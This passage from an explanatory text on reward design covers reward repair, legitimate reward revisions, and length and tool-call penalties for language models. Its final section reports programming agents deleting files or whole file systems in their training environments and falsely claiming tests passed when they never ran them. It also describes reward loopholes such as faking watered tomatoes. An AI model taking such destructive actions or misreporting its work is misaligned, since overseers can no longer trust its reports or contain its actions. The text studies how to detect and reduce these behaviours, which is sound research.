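Two raters who are also authors are a weak basis for general claims about what people find natural. They agreed well on whether an agent had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). This matters little for the humanoids, since 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, but more for robot arms, where the raters were often unsure.

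Replacing the human raters with an AI model doesn't solve the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, an AI judge's completion ratings for high-scoring agents differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relies on such a judge would get its least accurate feedback when its agents performed well.

A more targeted approach is to tell the language model what went wrong. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) run a short training session and look for warning signs, such as a high reward with few successes. They add these warnings to the language model's instructions, and the model revises the reward. In a task where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%.

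Much of the gain seems to come from general warnings about common mistakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three language models on two tasks, giving the same warnings to models that wrote a reward only once. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It may therefore help to give a language model, or a human designer, a list of common mistakes before the first draft.

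### Repairing a reward with comparisons

A designer who can see that a trip is bad may not know which term to change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose keeping the written reward and learning a correction g from people's comparisons:

repaired reward = written reward + g

In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and shows people the agent's trips alongside those of a reference policy, such as an older controller. If the planner takes the Detour and the older controller takes the Ring, a person will choose the Ring, although it scores 10 points lower under the traffic-only reward.

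Many corrections would reverse that order, so the method adds two preferences. The first is to leave both trips' scores alone where the written reward already ranks the pair correctly. The second is to lower the worse trip's score instead of raising the better one's where the ranking is wrong, because most known loopholes involve rewards that are too generous. Both preferences weaken over the rounds, in case that assumption is wrong.

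The researchers tested the method on the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks and on a small grid world. In the grid world, an agent should water tomatoes but can make them look watered by visiting a sprinkler. The method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and generally needed fewer comparisons. Even a randomly initialised reference policy worked. The comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with comparisons from people. In the insulin task, training an agent on the repaired reward for much longer eventually worsened its performance.

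A correction can also fix one bad route without fixing the error in the reward that caused it. After enough comparisons between the Ring and the Detour, g might lower the score of those particular country roads or of every minute of driving. Either change would send the car round the Ring, but only a penalty on minutes would also rule out a long road on the other side of the city. The designer should test the repaired reward on roads that were not in the comparisons.

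### Which revisions are legitimate

Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of trial and error. A designer may tune a separate shaping reward, because shaping is part of the learning method and not the task. A designer may also change the true reward after watching an agent, but only if the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of what people want. The table applies this rule to typical cases.

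| Observation | Revision | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Trips take 75 minutes | Add a penalty for minutes | Yes, because people care about time and the reward left it out |
| The agent rarely finds the destination | Add a separate potential-based reward for progress | Yes, as a learning aid |
| The agent refuses to drive because crashes lose so many points | Permanently lower the crash penalty | No, because crashes are as bad as before |
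| Cars keep taking one country road | Penalise that road | No, unless the road itself does harm that the reward leaves out |
| A new learning algorithm gets worse results | Change the weights until it does better | No, because the task hasn't changed |

The same edit to a reward function can be legitimate or not, depending on the reason for it. Raising the time penalty is legitimate if passengers say their time is worth more than the designer assumed, but not if the only reason is that it makes the training curve rise faster. Writing down the reason for each change helps other people check it.

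After each change, the designer should rerun all the earlier pair tests, because a correction for one pair can reverse another. Suppose the designer sees the 75-minute trips and adds a time penalty of 5 points per minute instead of 0.5. The Ring now beats the Detour by 225 points, and the parked car and the nine laps also lose heavily. But staying at home scores highest once the penalty exceeds 4 points per minute, so the planner never leaves.

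## Length and tool-use penalties in language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach language models to solve problems in mathematics and programming. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. It ignores how long the model reasoned and which tools it used, so it has the same fault as a route planner rewarded only for arriving. As *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, a correct answer earns the same after 50 tokens as after 2,000. (A token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.)

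### Why answers get longer

Under this reward, models often learn to write thousands of tokens before they answer. Some of the extra reasoning makes answers more accurate, some remains because the reward doesn't penalize it, and some comes from the way training code averages over tokens.

DeepSeek (2026) provides good evidence that longer reasoning can help. Its DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model accepts an effort setting from 1 to 100. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 lengthened the average response on MathArena Apex, a hard mathematics test, from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens, and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, responses at least doubled in length, but accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

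Some reasoning carries no penalty for length. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared two versions of a small model on competition mathematics, one trained to reason at length and one not. The reasoning version used five to eight times as many tokens, even on problems both versions answered correctly. Not all of the extra tokens are wasted, since a model can't always tell in advance which problems need them.

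The averaging error comes from the training method, not the reward. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers each question several times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, a 100-token answer gets −0.01 per token, while a 1,000-token answer gets only −0.001. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this teaches models to write short answers when they are right and long ones when they are wrong.

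Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and drops the division by the standard deviation. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems using each method. Answers kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward had nearly stopped improving, whereas under Dr. GRPO their length levelled off and wrong answers were much shorter. Answers still grew under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, so the averaging error doesn't explain all the growth. They also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method, and found that all five divide by length, although PPO's published formula doesn't.

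Researchers disagree about how much this division matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that its effects on right and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, and that it does more harm in a later method, GSPO. Dividing by the standard deviation can also lengthen answers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested that step separately on arithmetic puzzles and found that it lengthened answers early in training, entirely through the updates that make wrong answers less likely.

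*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes another correction, used in the DAPO method, that averages over all the tokens in a group so that each counts equally. A designer should fix the averaging before adding a length penalty. Otherwise the penalty has to compensate for the averaging error, and its size no longer reflects the resources a token uses.

### What a token has to earn

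The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each token:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0001 × tokens

At this rate, 4,000 extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.4 points, so they increase the average reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 40 percentage points. The table lists the average rewards of a 1,000-token attempt and a 5,000-token attempt, in that order, on three invented questions.

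| Chance of a correct answer, short and long attempt | Penalty of 0.0001 per token | Penalty of 0.00001 per token |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 98% | 0.85 against 0.48: short | 0.94 against 0.93: short |
| 10% and 45% | 0.00 against −0.05: short | 0.09 against 0.40: long |
| 10% and 60% | 0.00 against 0.10: long | 0.09 against 0.55: long |

The larger penalty makes the model give up on the second question, although longer reasoning would more than quadruple its chance of success. With the smaller penalty, the model reasons briefly on the easy question and at length on the other two. A uniform penalty can therefore suit both easy and hard questions if it is small enough.

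On MathArena Apex, DeepSeek's model used 57,000 more tokens to gain 40.3 percentage points. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, those tokens would add 0.4 to the reward and subtract 5.7. They would raise the total reward only if the penalty were below about 0.000007 per token. At 0.0001, no answer of more than 10,000 tokens can score above zero, so a model would do better to give a wrong answer immediately, just as a route planner penalized too heavily for distance would do better to stay at home.

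### Penalties with an adjustable budget

The right penalty depends on the user, since some people need a quick answer and others an accurate one. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the reward

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target − actual length|

L1-Exact was trained on 40,000 mathematics problems with random target lengths between 100 and 4,000 tokens. On mathematics tests, its output was typically within about 3% of the requested length. Its accuracy was about 1% below that of the same model trained without a target.

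This reward penalizes departures from the target, not length as such. If the target is 3,600 tokens and the model solves the problem in 600, stopping there loses 0.9 points, so the model has a reason to pad. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version, L1-Max, that treats the target as a maximum:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × clip(α × (target − actual length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

Here "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, shorter ones earn more, and slightly longer ones earn less but still more than a wrong answer, which always earns 0. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the model trained without a target and sometimes used half as many tokens as L1-Exact.

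DeepSeek uses a similar idea in a commercial model. It subtracts a length penalty from the reward:

penalty = min(C, k(b) × tokens / L), where k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

C is the largest possible deduction, L is a reference length, b is the effort setting, and b_min is the lowest effort setting used in training. k₀ scales the penalty, and τ sets how quickly it shrinks as effort rises. Training compares each answer only with others at the same effort setting, so the model isn't penalized for reasoning longer when a user asks for more effort.

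The exponential form follows from the rule that a model should stop when another token would raise its chance of success by less than the penalty for that token. DeepSeek assumes that the benefit of each further token shrinks exponentially, by a factor of e for every s tokens. Raising the effort setting by τ then adds s tokens to the best length, so equal increases in effort add equal amounts of reasoning. The rule stops working once the deduction reaches its cap C, because further tokens add no penalty.

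Users of DeepSeek's public service can choose effort settings of 50, 75 or 100. The company's tests covered a wider range:

| Test | Accuracy at effort 25 | Accuracy at effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning tests | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

The lowest setting saves about 60% of the tokens and loses eight or nine points of accuracy. Settings between 60 and 80 keep most of the accuracy while using less than half as many tokens as the highest setting. These figures compare settings of one model, so they don't show how accurate the model would have been without a length penalty.

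The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both a token limit and a linear penalty. The effort setting determines how many tokens the model may use in an attempt, and an attempt that uses them all ends without any reward for correctness. The penalty favours the shorter of two equally correct answers.

### When the penalty falls on the wrong answers

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) shows that a strict length penalty can reduce accuracy. Its models choose between options and are penalized once their reasoning passes a set number of tokens. With a threshold of 512 tokens, reasoning was about half as long as without a penalty, but accuracy was 52.9% rather than 61.7%. Without a penalty, however, about a third of attempts hit the 4,096-token limit before finishing, compared with about a tenth with a threshold of 3,072.

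Even a tiny length penalty can do harm on hard questions. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Without a penalty, all four score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, they score −0.1 to −0.4. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty a hundred times smaller would give the same advantages. The model therefore learns to give shorter answers to questions where it may need to reason for longer.

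One remedy is to penalize length only in correct answers. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes a method that does this by comparing each answer's length with the group's average. The paper's own version gives a bonus to short, reliably correct answers and never lowers a long answer's score, because a large deduction could make a long correct answer look like a wrong one.

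Other methods adjust the penalty to the difficulty of the question. The adaptive length penalty, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, estimates difficulty from how often the model succeeds. Suppose a penalty of 0.0001 per token is multiplied by the success rate. On a question the model gets right 90% of the time, 4,000 more tokens must raise the chance of a correct answer by 36 percentage points to offset the penalty, compared with 4 points on a question it gets right 10% of the time. If every attempt fails, the penalty is zero. *APR* (2026) lists related methods, including one that uses the shortest correct answer in the group as the target.

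These adjustments help with learning, but they don't reflect the computing power used. A token takes as much computing power on an easy question as on a hard one. Penalizing tokens less on hard questions makes sense as part of the true reward only if people value the answers to those questions more.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) avoids per-token penalties by giving the model several problems at once with a shared budget, such as 5,120 tokens for three problems. If the model spends too many tokens on the first, it may not finish the last. Suppose a wordy model finishes two problems and a concise one finishes all three, with a 60% chance of getting the third right. The concise model's average reward is then higher by 0.6/3, or 0.2. The follow-up paper, *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), argues that this penalizes only reasoning that leaves too few tokens for another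 answer, while a fixed penalty also falls on useful reasoning. But if the model can finish all three problems with tokens to spare, using the spare tokens doesn't lower its reward, just as extra minutes within the time limit didn't lower the planner's.

### Charging for tool calls

An agent built on a language model can search the web, open files and run programs. The result of each call stays in the text that the model processes on every later turn, so one useless search adds computation to the rest of the task. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, examined 221 attempts by two Qwen models at GAIA, a test whose questions take many steps and several tools. According to the language model they used as a judge, 68% of the agents' calls were unnecessary.

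To reduce such calls, they first estimate how many each training question needs, by having a language model trim a successful attempt to its essential steps. This budget B stays fixed during training. For a correct answer, the reward is

reward = 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u)), where u = calls / B + share of the evidence not found

Repeated calls count twice, and γ depends on whether the prompt asks for low or high effort. If γ is 1 and the agent finds all the evidence, a correct answer that uses exactly the budgeted number of calls earns 1. Making a fourth call when three were enough lowers the reward to 0.84, while making an eleventh when ten were enough lowers it only to 0.95.

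An agent that answers wrongly earns partial credit for the evidence it found, but always less than 0.5, and a correct answer always earns more than 0.5. The agent therefore can't come out ahead by making fewer tool calls and getting the answer wrong, as it can when a designer subtracts a penalty for each call. The table gives the results on GAIA's 165 validation questions.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained, low effort | Trained, high effort |
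|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.27 calls | 31.9%, 5.01 calls | 31.9%, 7.60 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.66 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

At low effort, the 9-billion model made 58.6% fewer calls and its score fell by 0.4 points. More than half of that reduction in calls came from attempts that had previously reached the 20-call limit, and nearly all of those attempts had ended in a wrong answer. On four other sets of questions, where most questions needed only two steps, the same model lost accuracy at both effort settings. On one of these sets, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort. These sets had fewer wasted calls to remove, so the penalty removed necessary ones.

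A badly designed penalty can stop an agent from using tools at all. Ye and colleagues also trained models with an earlier method, OTC-PO, which compares the number of tool calls in each attempt with the fewest in any correct attempt from the same group. That standard gets stricter as the agent makes fewer calls. The 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.01 calls per attempt after 300 training steps, although the two smaller models kept using tools. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can make an agent stop using tools because it hasn't yet learned when they are useful.

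*AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts the penalty for tool calls to the difficulty of the question. With at most one call allowed per question, it cut calls by 44.4% on a mathematics test and raised accuracy by 6.6 points over a method without such a penalty. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that when developers limit calls through the prompt alone, each saved call reduces accuracy disproportionately more on hard tasks.

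For teams of agents, DeepSeek penalizes time instead of calls, based on an estimate of how long the longest chain of sequential steps takes. If two agents work in parallel for ten and six minutes and a third step then takes five, the penalty covers 15 minutes, not 21. The six minutes add nothing to the penalty, so it gives no reason to avoid wasteful work that runs in parallel. DeepSeek also adds a bonus for delegating and communicating, which rewards a method instead of an outcome.

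### Penalizing misbehaviour that the tests miss

Programming agents usually earn their reward when a set of tests passes. The tests check the final result, so the agent is not penalized for anything it does along the way unless it makes a test fail. DeepSeek reports that its agents often crashed their training environments, for example by deleting essential programs or the whole file system. The company restricts what agents can access, treats a crash as a failed attempt and sends the training system a separate signal about the damage.

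Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MiRL*, add a reward term that targets specific misbehaviours. They had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt tasks in 2,017 command-line environments, and other language models marked its mistakes and sorted them by type. Eight types made up 52.1% of the 12,746 mistakes. The most common was false claims about tests, such as reporting that tests had passed when the model had not run them.

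Training then starts from the point just before one of these mistakes. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and another language model judges that it avoided the mistake in its next five steps, and 0 otherwise. An agent that skips its checks and happens to be right gets 0 even though the tests pass, because the same habit will fail when its first attempt is wrong.

The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time, using 189 environments throughout.

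| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments, reward for passing tests | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| Environments in which the mistakes occurred | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| Also starting just before a mistake | 45.3% | 18.0% |
| Also requiring the agent to avoid the mistake | 51.8% | 21.3% |

The behaviour term added 6.5 points on one benchmark and 3.3 on the other. In new situations where the original model had made false claims about tests, the model repeated the mistake 26.7% of the time before training and 8.1% after. When measured with a second judge that was not used in the reward, the rate fell from 29.8% to 11.7%, so the model had probably not just learned to satisfy the first judge.

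Other researchers had trained a model only to pass tests, using a pool of 14,600 environments. It still made false claims 22.5% of the time by the first judge's count, and it printed binary files as text about five times as often as the original model. However, its training differed in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the behaviour term.

Requiring both conditions makes rewards rarer. In 42.2% of groups, every attempt earned 0 and the agent learned nothing from them, compared with 27.3% for the reward based on tests alone. Tian and colleagues used only one base model and trained each version once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The term also covers only the mistake the judge looks for, and only for five steps, so a false claim in the sixth step does not lower the agent's reward if the tests pass.
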